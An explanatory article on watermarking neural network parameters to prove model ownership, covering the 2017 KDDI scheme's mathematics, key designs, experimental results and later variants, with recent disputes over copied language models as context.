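# Watermarking the parameters of neural networks: how a secret bit vector is embedded, keyed and read to show who made a model

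## What is a parameter watermark, and what is it for?

A parameter watermark is a string of bits that the maker of a neural network hides in the network's parameters (its stored numbers) and can later read with a secret key. It gives the maker evidence that a copy of the network is theirs, much as a photographer can hide a mark in a digital picture before publishing it. The method dates from 2017, when researchers at KDDI Research, the laboratory of a Japanese telecommunications company, tried it on networks that classify images. The need has grown since then because many companies now publish the parameters of large language models, and anyone who downloads them can change a model slightly and offer it under another name.

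Suppose a company releases such a model, and months later a rival sells one that does much the same things about equally well. The rival says it trained its model from scratch. A verifier, perhaps a court expert or an auditor, has to decide whether the second model is a copy of the first. Similar behaviour is only weak evidence of copying, because two firms that train similar networks on similar data will end up with similar models.

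Something close to this happened in South Korea in January 2026. Ko Seokhyun, head of Sionic AI, wrote on LinkedIn that Solar Open 100B, a language model by the Korean firm Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government project that required models built from scratch. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was that some of the two models' parameters were 96.8% similar. Upstage opened its whole training record at a public session the next day, and Ko apologised the day after that.

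Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later explained the error. Ko had used cosine similarity to compare LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that scale the signals inside each layer. These weights are mostly positive in many language models, so their cosine similarity is close to 1 even for unrelated models. Once the analysts subtracted each model's average, the correlation between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01. It stayed near 1.0 for a model that another company had derived from GLM, and was about 0.02 for an unrelated Microsoft model.

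Ko was looking for what specialists call a fingerprint, a trait that a model picks up in training without anyone planting it and that its descendants keep. Much better fingerprints than his exist, but anyone who uses one has to establish how similar unrelated models are. *AttnDiff* (2026), which presents a fingerprinting method, warns that wrong attribution could lead to legal accusations against legitimate developers. Half a year before the Korean dispute, an entity called HonestAGI had reported an "extraordinary correlation" between a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's. Huawei's laboratory replied that it had developed the model independently, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

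The maker of a watermarked model picks the bits before release, and the verifier checks whether the same bits can be read from the suspect model's parameters. Only models descended from the marked one should contain them. In principle, a watermark also helps with a problem that *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes, where an auditor may know that two models are related but not which came first. All of this assumes that the claimant fixed the bits and the key beforehand, rather than working them out afterwards to fit the suspect model.

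### Where the idea came from

Yusuke Uchida, Yuki Nagai and Shigeyuki Sakazawa of KDDI Research and Shin'ichi Satoh of Japan's National Institute of Informatics proposed the method in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had tried to watermark a deep neural network before. Training a very deep image network took several weeks on the best hardware of the day, so researchers had begun to share trained networks on public sites. The four expected shops for trained models to follow, similar to Google Play or the App Store, where sellers would want a way to recognise stolen models.

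A year later, in an extended version titled *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks*, Nagai, Uchida and colleagues (2018) argued that a company's advantage lies in the content of its trained network, since competitors can use the same design, and that trained models could therefore count as intellectual property. They left aside whether copyright law protects such models. They also considered a second use, in which an owner who gives a model to several customers puts a different string into each copy, so that the owner can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it.

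### Weights, layers and training

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters. Anyone who has the design and the weights has a working copy of the network.

The KDDI experiments used convolutional layers, which suit images. Each layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. The network slides each filter across the picture and computes at every position how well the patch underneath fits the filter's pattern. One filter might respond to vertical edges and another to a patch of colour. One of the layers that Uchida and colleagues watermarked had 64 filters, each three positions wide, three high and 64 numbers deep, for a total of 36,864 weights.

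Training starts these weights at random values and compares the network's answers with the correct ones. The training loss is a single number that is large when the answers are bad, and the training program changes all the weights in many small steps to reduce it. Engineers often add a term called a regularizer to this loss, which depends only on the weights. The most common regularizer is the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights and so makes the network less likely to fit the quirks of its training examples. Uchida and colleagues realized that they could instead add a term that is small when the watermark's bits can be read correctly from the weights. A single training run then fits the network to its task and embeds the watermark.

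A network can carry the watermark because it has far more weights than its task needs. Many settings of the weights perform the task about equally well, so the extra loss term only has to steer training towards one that also encodes the chosen string.

Weights rarely stay as the maker left them. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on new data for a new purpose, and it costs far less than starting afresh. This further training can be extensive. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding tool, confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor executive said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest was Cursor's own training. The connection came out by luck,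 when a developer, as VentureBeat reported, found the base model's identifier in Cursor's network traffic. Moonshot described an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, so a verifier who establishes that one model descends from another must still ask whether there was permission.

Pruning is a milder change: engineers set the smallest weights to zero so that the network takes less memory and runs on weaker devices.

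Distillation is more drastic. It trains a second network, which can start from random weights, to reproduce the first network's answers. The second network gains at least some of the first's abilities, but a string embedded in the first network's weights has no direct route into the second's. Distillation is a current concern for large laboratories. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September 2026, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

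### Ways of reading a watermark

A verifier's options depend first on access to the network. Reading is white-box when the verifier can inspect the inside of the network, and black-box when the verifier can only send it queries and see the answers. The KDDI method is white-box, so, as Nagai and colleagues conceded, the owner cannot check for the mark if a thief keeps the model on a server and sells only its answers. Many commercial models now reach their users this way, through a query interface (an API), and *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a significant limit on white-box marks. In the dispute imagined above, the verifier would need the rival to publish its weights or hand them over.

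Black-box marks avoid that difficulty. The maker trains the network to give chosen answers to secret inputs, such as prearranged labels for a set of odd pictures, and later tries those inputs on the suspect model. *SEW* (2026) compares this to planting a backdoor, a hidden function that only a special input sets off. However, *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) finds black-box methods generally less robust, because a thief can disturb the model's outputs or reconstruct the secret inputs.

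Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, also distinguish watermarks by where they can be read. A static watermark can be read from the weights alone, which stay the same whatever the input. A dynamic watermark appears only in the network's behaviour when someone feeds it the chosen inputs. Static watermarks are always white-box, because reading them requires access to the weights. Dynamic watermarks can be black-box, as with the odd pictures, or white-box, if the verifier looks at the intermediate values inside the network while it processes the chosen input.

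Dynamic marks are easy to confuse with watermarks in a model's output. Anthropic announced an output watermark in August 2026 for the text its Claude models write. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a secret key settles random choices between equally suitable words, so that a key holder can estimate how likely it is that Claude had a part in a passage. Anthropic says this mark in the text has no bearing on ownership, whereas a parameter watermark is in the model's weights and supports a claim to the model itself.

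Watermarks also differ in how much information they carry. A multi-bit watermark holds a message, such as a customer's number, which the verifier reads by recovering each bit. A zero-bit watermark holds no message, so the verifier only tests whether one known mark is present. Li and colleagues note that zero-bit watermarks generally survive more damage and that black-box schemes mostly use them, although *SEW* points to recent black-box schemes that carry several bits. The KDDI watermark is multi-bit and static, with 256 bits in most of the experiments.

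### What a watermark has to do

The network that carries the mark is the host network, the job it was made for is its original task, and the number of bits in the mark is the payload. Nagai and colleagues and Li and colleagues give largely the same list of requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning for a parameter watermark |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | The host network performs its original task about as well as it would without the mark |
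| Robustness | The bits remain readable after ordinary changes, chiefly fine-tuning and pruning |
| Security | People without the key cannot read or alter the mark, and cannot destroy it without badly damaging the network |
| Payload | The mark holds as many bits as its purpose needs |
| Reliable reading | Every bit comes back correctly from an unaltered host network, and unmarked networks seldom pass for marked ones |
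| Efficiency | Embedding adds little to the cost of training, and reading is quick |

The usual measure of how reliably a multi-bit mark can be read is the bit error rate (BER), the share of bits that the verifier reads wrongly. It should be zero in a marked network that has not been altered. A rate of about 0.5 means none of the mark is left, because random guessing would do as well.

Li and colleagues distinguish robustness from security by intent. A watermark is robust if it survives changes that people make in normal use, and secure if it survives deliberate attacks such as overwriting, in which an attacker embeds a second watermark to make the first unreadable. The distinction is helpful for thinking about schemes but is less clear in practice, because someone who fine-tunes a stolen model to suit their own customers may erase a watermark they never knew about.

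These aims conflict, most clearly over payload. Li and colleagues draw the conflict as a triangle with payload, fidelity and robustness at the corners. To make a bit robust, the maker spreads it over many weights, so that damage to some of them does not flip it. But a layer has a limited number of weights, and each added bit has to share them with the others. The maker can instead add spare bits that let a reader correct errors, but these take up room that the message could have used. A larger payload also reduces fidelity. Each bit adds a condition that the weights must meet on top of doing the original task, so with more bits, fewer of the settings that do the task well meet every condition.

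Most of this vocabulary comes from image watermarking, which has the same three-way trade-off, but fidelity means something different for networks. People look at a picture's pixels, so whoever marks a picture must keep each change too small to see, and can measure the damage by comparing the marked picture with the original. A network's weights matter only through their effect on how the network performs, so its maker can change them a lot if the network still performs well.

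The size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to the harm it does, and a small change in the wrong place can reduce accuracy. Nagai and colleagues tried the method used for images, adjusting the weights of a finished network while keeping them as close as possible to their old values. By the time all the bits could be read, the network had become noticeably worse at its task. They therefore chose to embed the mark during training, when the training loss helps preserve performance. A network marked this way has no unmarked original to compare it with, so its makers can judge fidelity only by training a second network without the mark and testing both.

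## How is a bit vector written into a layer's weights?

The KDDI scheme reduces one layer of the host network to a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a secret matrix and reads each bit from the sign of one number in the product. An extra training loss writes the bits, and its form follows from this reading rule.

### From a layer to a carrier vector

Suppose a convolutional layer has L filters, each S positions wide, S high and D deep, where D is the number of channels (separate grids of numbers) that the layer receives from the one before it. Together the filters form a four-way array, or tensor, W of size S × S × D × L. Uchida and colleagues leave out the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its outputs, and average the weights at each position over all the filters:

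$$\overline{W}_{ijk}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}W_{ijkl}$$

Flattening these averages (listing them in a fixed order) gives the carrier vector w, which has M = S·S·D numbers. The layer of 36,864 weights from the previous section has S = 3 and D = L = 64, so w has 576 numbers.

The method averages the weights across a layer's filters because the order of the filters is arbitrary. Anyone can shuffle them without changing the network's outputs, as long as they reorder the next layer's weights to match. A key tied to individual weights by filter number would then apply to the wrong ones, but the average stays the same. Averaging doesn't protect against shuffling the filters one layer earlier, which changes the order of the D channels and therefore the order of the numbers in w. A verifier would have to put the channels back in order before reading the watermark.

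### Reading the bits

The key matrix X has one row for each of the T bits and one column for each of the M numbers in w. To read bit j, the verifier multiplies each number in w by the matching entry in row j and adds up the products. The sum is called the projection of w onto row j:

$$z_j=\sum_{i=1}^{M}X_{ji}w_i$$

The bit is 1 if $z_j \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. Only the sign matters, so doubling every number in w would not change the watermark.

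The rows can have only one or two non-zero entries, but in most of the KDDI experiments every entry of X is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each bit then depends on all 576 numbers, and all 256 bits share them. Li and colleagues identify this as spread spectrum, a technique from image watermarking, and explain that the bits can share the same weights because random rows are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another). With 576 columns, the dot product of a row with itself is about 576, while its dot product with another row typically has a magnitude of around 24. Adding a small multiple of row j to w therefore changes $z_j$ a lot and each of the other projections only slightly.

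But with 255 other rows, the slight movements add up. Suppose the maker built w by adding the 256 rows together, with a plus sign for each 1 and a minus sign for each 0. Each projection would get a push of about 576 in the right direction and a random disturbance of typical size 383 (24 times the square root of 255), so about one bit in fifteen would come out wrong. Training avoids these errors because it depends at each step on the current projections and keeps correcting any that are still on the wrong side. Li and colleagues relate this to what watermarking specialists call informed embedding, which adapts the mark to its host and allows error-free reading from an unaltered copy.

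### The embedding loss and its gradient

Training works by following slopes, and a sign has no useful slope: a tiny change in the weights nearly always leaves it the same. The scheme therefore replaces the sign with a smooth curve during training, the sigmoid:

$$y_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_j}}$$

This value lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when the projection is zero, so rounding it gives the same bit as before. The embedding loss is the cross-entropy between these soft bits and the target bits $b_j$:

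$$E_R(w)=-\sum_{j=1}^{T}\big[b_j\log y_j+(1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\big]$$

For a bit that should be 1, only the term $-\log y_j$ remains. It is close to zero when $y_j$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $y_j$ approaches 0. For a bit that should be 0, the same happens in reverse. The training program then minimises

$$E(w)=E_0(w)+\lambda E_R(w)$$

where $E_0$ is the ordinary loss for the original task and λ says how heavily the watermark counts against it.

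The reading rule has the form of a perceptron, the simplest neural classifier, and cross-entropy is the usual loss for training one, but here the roles of w and X are swapped. In a normal perceptron, w would be the input and training would adjust X. Watermarking instead adjusts w during training and keeps X fixed, because X is the secret key. Uchida and colleagues warn that this may be confusing.

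The gradient of the embedding loss has a simple form. For a single bit, the slope of the loss with respect to $y_j$ is $-b_j/y_j+(1-b_j)/(1-y_j)$, and the slope of the sigmoid is $y_j(1-y_j)$. Their product simplifies to $y_j-b_j$, which is just the error in the soft bit. Changing $w_i$ by one unit changes $z_j$ by $X_{ji}$. Multiplying these together and summing over the bits gives

$$\nabla E_R(w)=\sum_{j=1}^{T}(y_j-b_j)\,X_j$$

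where $X_j$ is row j of the key matrix. Training moves against the gradient, so each step adds to w a bit of every row whose target is 1 and subtracts a bit of every row whose target is 0. The amount depends on the error. A bit that should be 1 and currently has a soft value of 0.1 contributes 0.9 of its row (times λ and the step size), and one that already stands at 0.99 contributes only 0.01.

The contribution never quite reaches zero. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González (2020), in *Adam and the Ants*, point out that the loss keeps pushing each projection towards plus or minus infinity, even though being on the correct side of zero is enough to read the bit. The surplus provides a safety margin against later changes to the weights. In practice, the task loss and the usual penalty on large weights limit it.

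Training changes the individual weights in W, and w changes as a result. Each element of w is the average of the weights at one position across all L filters, so the embedding loss has the same gradient for each of those weights, 1/L times its gradient for that element of w. The embedding loss therefore shifts all the filters by the same amount and doesn't directly affect the differences between them, which the task loss can still change.

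The training algorithm also affects how the gradient changes the weights. The KDDI researchers used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Many engineers prefer Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González compared the two for a watermark whose bits are all 1. Near the start, when w is close to zero and every soft bit is close to 0.5, the gradient is roughly minus half the sum of the key's rows. SGD moves each weight at a speed that depends on its entry in that sum. With Adam, the size of the entry almost cancels out, so most weights move at about the same speed and only the direction differs. Both algorithms write the bits, but Adam leaves a pattern in the weights that an outsider can notice.

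### A worked example

Take a carrier vector with four numbers and a watermark of two bits, both of which should be 1:

- w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, −0.3)
- row 1 of X = (1, 0.5, −1, 0.2)
- row 2 of X = (−0.5, 1, 0.3, −1)

The first projection is 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.4 − 0.06 = −0.31, so the first bit reads as 0 when it should be 1. The second is −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.12 + 0.3 = 0.22, so the second bit already reads correctly as 1. The sigmoid turns the projections into soft bits of 0.42 and 0.55, and subtracting the target of 1 from each gives errors of −0.58 and −0.45.

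The gradient is −0.58 times row 1 plus −0.45 times row 2, or about (−0.35, −0.73, 0.44, 0.33). One step of size 0.5 on the embedding loss alone subtracts half of this from w and gives (0.38, 0.27, 0.18, −0.46).

| | Projection before | Soft bit before | Projection after | Soft bit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 | −0.31 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Bit 2 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Both bits now read as 1, and the embedding loss has fallen from 1.45 to 1.02. The rows interfered slightly with each other because their dot product is −0.5 rather than zero. The first projection rose by 0.66 because of its own row and fell by 0.11 because of the other.

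Real training takes far smaller steps. With the KDDI settings (an initial step size of 0.1, λ of 0.01 and 64 filters), the factor in front of the gradient for w is about 32,000 times smaller than the 0.5 used here. But the rows are much longer, so a given change in w moves the projections further, and the program repeats the step about 156,000 times.

### The original experiments

The host network was a wide residual network, a type of image classifier with layers grouped into blocks. A shortcut around each block adds the block's input to its output, and the layers have more filters than in an ordinary residual network. The small KDDI version had an initial convolutional layer, three groups (conv 2, conv 3 and conv 4) with one two-layer block each, and a final fully connected layer for classification. The researchers trained it on 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000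 colour pictures, 32 pixels square, in ten classes. They kept the other 10,000 for testing.

Training ran for 200 passes through the images, in batches of 64, and the step size was cut to a fifth after 60, 120 and 160 passes. In the main experiments, the watermark had 256 bits and went into the second convolutional layer of the conv 2 group, where the carrier vector's length, M, is 576. For the corresponding layers in conv 3 and conv 4, M is 1,152 and 2,304.

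All 256 target bits were 1. With a random key, this makes the test no easier, because flipping the signs of a key row turns a target of 1 into a target of 0, and the flipped row is just as likely to be drawn as the original. The choice could matter if each key row selected a single number, since all the selected numbers would then have to become positive.

Uchida and colleagues also published their code, which adds the embedding loss as a custom regularizer in Keras, a neural network library. The code includes a run without the watermark for comparison. It depends on old versions of Keras, because later ones dropped support for this kind of regularizer.

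#### Which layer?

The method also works on fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The KDDI researchers avoided them because people who fine-tune a network often replace these layers, which would remove any watermark in them. For example, a network that sorts pictures into ten classes ends in a layer with ten outputs, so someone who wants to recognise 101 kinds of object has to replace that layer.

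Nagai and colleagues argue more generally for a layer near the input. They expect fine-tuning to change the weights there less than near the output, and someone adapting the network to a new task may well leave that part of the design alone. They offered this to explain why the mark survived in their tests, but did not test it separately. *White Box Watermarking for Convolution Layers in Fine-Tuning Model* compares layers by measuring how well they hide the message and how much of its performance the network keeps.

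#### How large should λ be?

If λ is too small, the task loss dominates and some bits stay wrong, but if it is too large, the watermark interferes with the task. The KDDI team used 0.01 in all its training experiments. MPAI, a standards organisation for AI-based data coding, has since tested the 2017 scheme on two other image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet8, as part of its technical specification for tracing neural networks (MPAI, 2026). It reports that a λ of 0.001 left 14% of the bits wrong in VGG16 and 25% in ResNet8, although it also describes the watermark as successfully retrieved in every case. There were no errors at 0.01, 0.1 or 1. The results support the original setting of 0.01, at which the performance of VGG16 differed from that of an unmarked copy by 2%, compared with 11% at a λ of 1.

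MPAI also found that the mark was in place after about 500 batches of training pictures on average. In the KDDI setting, one pass through the data took 782 batches. If the mark forms as quickly there, the bits are readable for nearly all of the training, which gives the network plenty of time to adjust to them. Embedding the mark made training take about 17% longer.

The effect of setting λ to 0.01 depends on whether it multiplies the sum of the embedding loss over all the bits or the average per bit. The formula uses the sum, but the losses that Nagai and colleagues report can only be averages. They give 1.066 for a network without a watermark, whereas the sum over 256 bits would be about 177 even if every soft bit were 0.5. For the same λ, using the average makes the gradient of the embedding term 256 times smaller. Read as an average, their loss of 0.000476 for the marked network corresponds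 to soft bits of about 0.9995 and projections of about 7.6, well away from zero.

### Why should this not harm the network?

The scheme relies on many settings of the weights doing the task about equally well. Uchida and colleagues expect this because of local minima, which are settings that no small change can improve. They describe it as well known that a deep network has many local minima and that nearly all are about as good as the best possible setting. If so, there should be a good setting that encodes whatever bit string the maker chooses.

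One of the two works they cite for this is *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014), which compares a simplified network to a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. It shows that in large networks of this kind the lowest minima lie in a narrow band just above the best possible loss, and that the number of minima outside the band falls exponentially as the network grows. The proof assumes that the network's variables are independent and that its weights are redundant and, in a certain sense, uniform. Choromanska and Henaff acknowledge that real networks have strong dependencies, although their simulations behaved much like the model. They only conjectured that ordinary training ends up in the band.

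*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) says the result needs more unrealistic assumptions than other work on the subject, and *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) calls several of those assumptions undesirable. The model also describes fully connected networks, whereas the KDDI host was convolutional and had shortcut connections.

Even if the result applied in full, it would not quite be enough, because it covers how good the minima are but not where they lie. Each bit of the watermark restricts w to one side of a plane through the origin, and 256 bits restrict it to a thin wedge of the possible values. The argument holds only if there is a good minimum inside that wedge and training finds it. Adding the embedding loss also changes the function that training minimizes, so training may stop at a point that is not a minimum of the task loss.

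A simpler argument, which doesn't involve magnets, also suggests that good networks exist for a great many strings. Shuffling the 64 filters of the preceding layer, with matching changes around it, gives about 10^89 networks that compute exactly the same thing. Their carrier vectors list the same numbers in different orders, so they generally give different bits. There are only about 10^77 strings of 256 bits, which makes the researchers' expectation plausible. This doesn't prove that every string appears among the shuffled networks, and nobody could find the right network by shuffling.

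The evidence for the method is experimental. A network marked with a random key made about as many mistakes on the test images as an unmarked one.

### A general form

Many later schemes keep the outline of this procedure and replace one part of it. Wang and Kerschbaum (2021), in *RIGA*, set out the general form. Let θ stand for all the weights of the network. Reading takes two steps, each with its own part of the secret key:

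$$q=g(\theta,k_1),\qquad m=e(q,k_2)$$

The function g chooses or computes some features q of the network, and the extractor e turns them into a message m. To embed a message b, the maker picks a measure of distance d between messages and adds it to the task loss:

$$E=E_0+\lambda\,d\big(e(g(\theta,k_1),k_2),\,b\big)$$

In the 2017 scheme, g selects the layer specified by $k_1$ and averages its filters. The extractor e projects the averaged weights using the key matrix X, which is $k_2$, and applies the sigmoid. The distance d is the cross-entropy. Wang and Kerschbaum's formula for d omits the minus sign, so training with it as written would drive the bits away from their targets. They suggest the bit error rate as a simple choice of d, but that rate changes only in jumps, so gradient-based training needs a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy.

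Some schemes that look quite different also fit this form. DeepSigns, by Rouhani and colleagues, reads the values inside a layer while the network processes secret inputs. *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (2021) uses the slopes of the classification loss at chosen nodes. ST-DM, which Li and colleagues describe, keeps the KDDI features but changes how the projections become bits.

| Scheme | Features (g) | Extractor (e) |
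|---|---|---|
| KDDI, 2017 | Filter averages of one layer | Projection onto the key's rows, then a threshold at zero |
| DeepSigns | Values inside one layer for secret inputs | As in 2017 |
| *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* | Loss gradients at chosen nodes, averaged over pictures of one class | As in 2017, with key entries between −1 and 1 |
| ST-DM | As in 2017 | Projection, then a function that alternates between 0 and 1 |
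| RIGA | Weights of one layer, averaged over filters if it is convolutional | A small neural network |

ST-DM divides the number line into narrow, alternating stripes that stand for 1 and 0. With Li and colleagues' settings, each stripe is about 0.31 wide. In the worked example, the first projection of −0.31 lies in a stripe for 0, but the next stripe for 1 begins at −0.314. A shift of less than 0.005 would correct the bit, whereas the KDDI rule requires a shift of 0.31. The maker can therefore embed the same bits with smaller changes to the weights. However, even a projection in the middle of a stripe is only 0.16 away from a stripe for the wrong bit.

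Yao, Song and Jin, in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, instead change how the features are chosen. They hash a secret key with a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and use the resulting bits both as the watermark and as a filter that selects which parameters carry it.

RIGA makes the biggest change to the extractor, replacing its matrix with a three-layer neural network that the maker trains at the same time as the host. This allows richer messages, and Wang and Kerschbaum embedded a 128 × 128-pixel colour logo as well as 256-bit strings. They marked a fully connected layer in one host, a convolutional layer in another and part of a recurrent layer, a type used for text, in a third. Another network, trained to distinguish marked weights from unmarked ones, helps hide the mark.

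A trainable extractor could learn to ignore the weights and return the maker's message for any network. To prevent this, Wang and Kerschbaum trained 500 unmarked networks for each host and taught the extractor to return random messages for them. RIGA trains its extractor along with the marked network, so the maker can deposit the finished key with a third party only after training, whereas the maker of a 2017-style watermark can draw the key matrix and deposit it before training begins.

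## How do direct, difference and random keys differ?

The reading rule works with any key matrix X of the right size, and Uchida and colleagues tried three designs. A direct key stores each bit in one number of the carrier vector w, a difference key stores it in the difference between two numbers, and a random key spreads it over the whole vector. They preferred the random key and used it in all their later tests.

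### Building the matrices

In a direct key, each row has a single 1 and is otherwise filled with zeros. The projection is then just the number in w that the 1 picks out, and the bit is 1 if that number is zero or more. In a difference key, each row has one 1 and one −1. The projection is the first number minus the second, so the bit depends on which of the two is larger, and adding the same amount to every number in w changes nothing. For a random key, the maker draws every entry independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Here is a small example of each, for two bits and four numbers:

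$$X^{\text{direct}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad X^{\text{diff}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&-1\\0&1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$$X^{\text{random}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1.3&0.8&0.2\\-0.7&0.4&-0.1&1.6\end{pmatrix}$$

All three keys give the bits 1 and 0 when applied to the vector from the earlier worked example, w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, −0.3). The projections are 0.4 and −0.1 for the direct key, 0.5 and −0.5 for the difference key, and 0.49 and −0.70 for the random key.

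Now suppose someone raises the second number from −0.1 to 0.1. The direct key's second bit flips, because it depends on that number alone. The other two keys still give 1 and 0. The random key's projections both move, to 0.23 and −0.62, but neither crosses zero.

The main KDDI experiment embeds 256 bits in 576 numbers. A direct key uses 256 of these numbers if each bit has its own, a difference key uses 512 if no number is used for two bits, and a random key uses all 576.

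MPAI allows random keys with entries drawn from 0 and 1, from −1 and 1, or from a normal distribution. A key of −1s and 1s behaves much like a normally distributed one, because its rows are also nearly orthogonal. The rows of a key of 0s and 1s overlap more. If half the entries are 1, any two rows both have a 1 in about a quarter of the columns, so adjusting the weights along one row to raise its bit's projection also raises every other projection about half as much. This helps when all the bits should be 1, as in the KDDI tests, but makes a mix of 0s and 1s harder to embed.

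### The comparison with 256 bits

Nagai and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 once without a watermark and once with each kind of key. They read all 256 bits correctly from all three watermarked networks, but the keys differed in how firmly training embedded the bits and how it changed the weights. The third column below shows the typical projection that corresponds to each loss, assuming the losses are averages per bit.

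| Key | Test error | Embedding loss | Typical projection | Histogram of the layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 8.04% | – | – | Baseline |
| Direct | 8.21% | 0.124 | 2.0 | Many large weights, with a peak near 2 |
| Difference | 8.37% | 0.062 | 2.7 | Most weights pushed up or down |
| Random | 7.97% | 0.000476 | 7.6 | Close to the baseline |

The test errors are too close together to rank the keys. The network made between 797 and 837 mistakes on 10,000 pictures, and an error rate of 8% measured on that many pictures has a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points. The figures are also the best that each network reached during training. They do support the claim that none of the keys does much harm.

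The embedding losses differ far more. The direct key's loss is 260 times the random key's, and the difference key's is 130 times. With the direct and difference keys, the embedding loss also made up most of the total training loss. Nagai and colleagues took this as a sign that it is hard to embed a bit in one number, or even in the difference between two.

Secrecy depends on the histograms, which count the layer's 36,864 individual weights by size, before any averaging over filters. Each number in w is the average of 64 weights, so raising 256 of those numbers to about 2 raises 16,384 weights, or 44% of the layer, by about 2 on average. This explains the direct key's peak. A mixed bit string would have produced two smaller peaks, one on each side of zero. The difference key moves up to 512 numbers, and so up to 89% of the layer's weights, half of them up and half down. Anyone who plots the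 weights of either network can see that this layer is unusual.

Later results showed that the random key's clean histogram depends on training with SGD, since Adam produces two spikes. In 2020, He, Kang and Sakamoto, in *A Parameters Sharing Watermarking Technique for Convolutional Neural Network Model*, embedded KDDI-style marks in two other image classifiers, also trained with SGD. In VGG-11, one version of their own scheme changed the histogram less than the KDDI mark did. In MobileNet V2, where the marked layer had only 1,296 weights, none of the methods they tried preserved the histogram.

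### Why does the random key change the weights less?

The KDDI papers show the difference between the keys but don't calculate it. We calculate it here by finding the smallest change δ to w that moves every projection by the same amount m in the direction its bit requires. We measure the size of δ by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

With a direct key, each of the T selected numbers has to move by m. The squares add up to Tm², so the length is

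$$\|\delta\|=m\sqrt{T}$$

With a difference key and disjoint pairs, the cheapest way to widen a gap by m is to raise one number by m/2 and lower the other by m/2. Each pair adds m²/2 to the sum of squares, which gives

$$\|\delta\|=m\sqrt{T/2}$$

With a random key, the conditions are Xδ = ms, where s lists a +1 for each bit that should be 1 and a −1 for each bit that should be 0. There are 576 unknowns and only 256 conditions, so many changes would do. The shortest is a weighted sum of the key's rows:

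$$\delta=X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}ms,\qquad \|\delta\|^2=m^2\,s^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}s$$

The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot products between the rows. When the entries of X are standard normal, its inverse is on average the identity matrix divided by M − T − 1, a standard result about what statisticians call the Wishart distribution. Since s has T entries of size 1,

$$\|\delta\|\approx m\sqrt{\frac{T}{M-T-1}}$$

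For T = 256, M = 576 and m = 5, the three lengths are 80, 57 and about 4.5. SGD also tends towards this shortest route. The gradient of the embedding loss is a weighted sum of the key's rows, so training on that loss alone moves w only in directions that help to write bits.

| Key | Length of one row | Smallest change for m = 5 | Change implied by the reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 80 | 32 |
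| Difference | 1.4 | 57 | 31 |
| Random | about 24 | 4.5 | 6.9 |

The last column uses the typical projections from the KDDI experiment in place of m = 5. With the direct and difference keys, training stopped at projections of 2.0 and 2.7, well short of 5, yet it still had to change w more than four times as much as with the random key. The unmarked network's loss of 1.066 implies that its carrier vector w had a length of only about 2, so the direct and difference keys made w many times longer than it would otherwise have been.

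The random key loses its advantage as T approaches M, because the denominator in the formula shrinks and the necessary change grows quickly. With 512 bits in the same layer, the change would be about 14.

#### How much of this is due to spreading?

The direct and random keys differ less than the comparison suggests. A row of the random key is about 24 long and a row of the direct key has length 1, so the same movement in w can produce a much larger projection with the random key. If the maker replaced each 1 in the direct key with 24, the smallest change would fall from 80 to 3.3. The random key needs slightly more, 4.5, because its rows aren't exactly orthogonal. A key with exactly orthogonal rows of length 1, spread over all of w, would need a change of 80, the same as the original direct key.

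Making the rows longer has the same effect as making the sigmoid steeper. Li and colleagues write the sigmoid with an adjustable steepness and note that the KDDI scheme leaves it at 1. The KDDI comparison therefore changed both the spread of the key and its scale, and most of the difference in the size of the distortion comes from the scale.

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González tested both kinds of spread-out key on FFDNet, a network that removes noise from pictures. They embedded 256 bits with SGD and stopped once every bit was right. Normal random keys lowered the quality of the cleaned pictures by about 0.45 decibels. Orthonormal keys, whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, lowered it by only 0.1 decibels and disturbed the distribution of weights about half as much. But the orthonormal keys took 98,510 training steps instead of 42,780, even with λ set four times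 as high.

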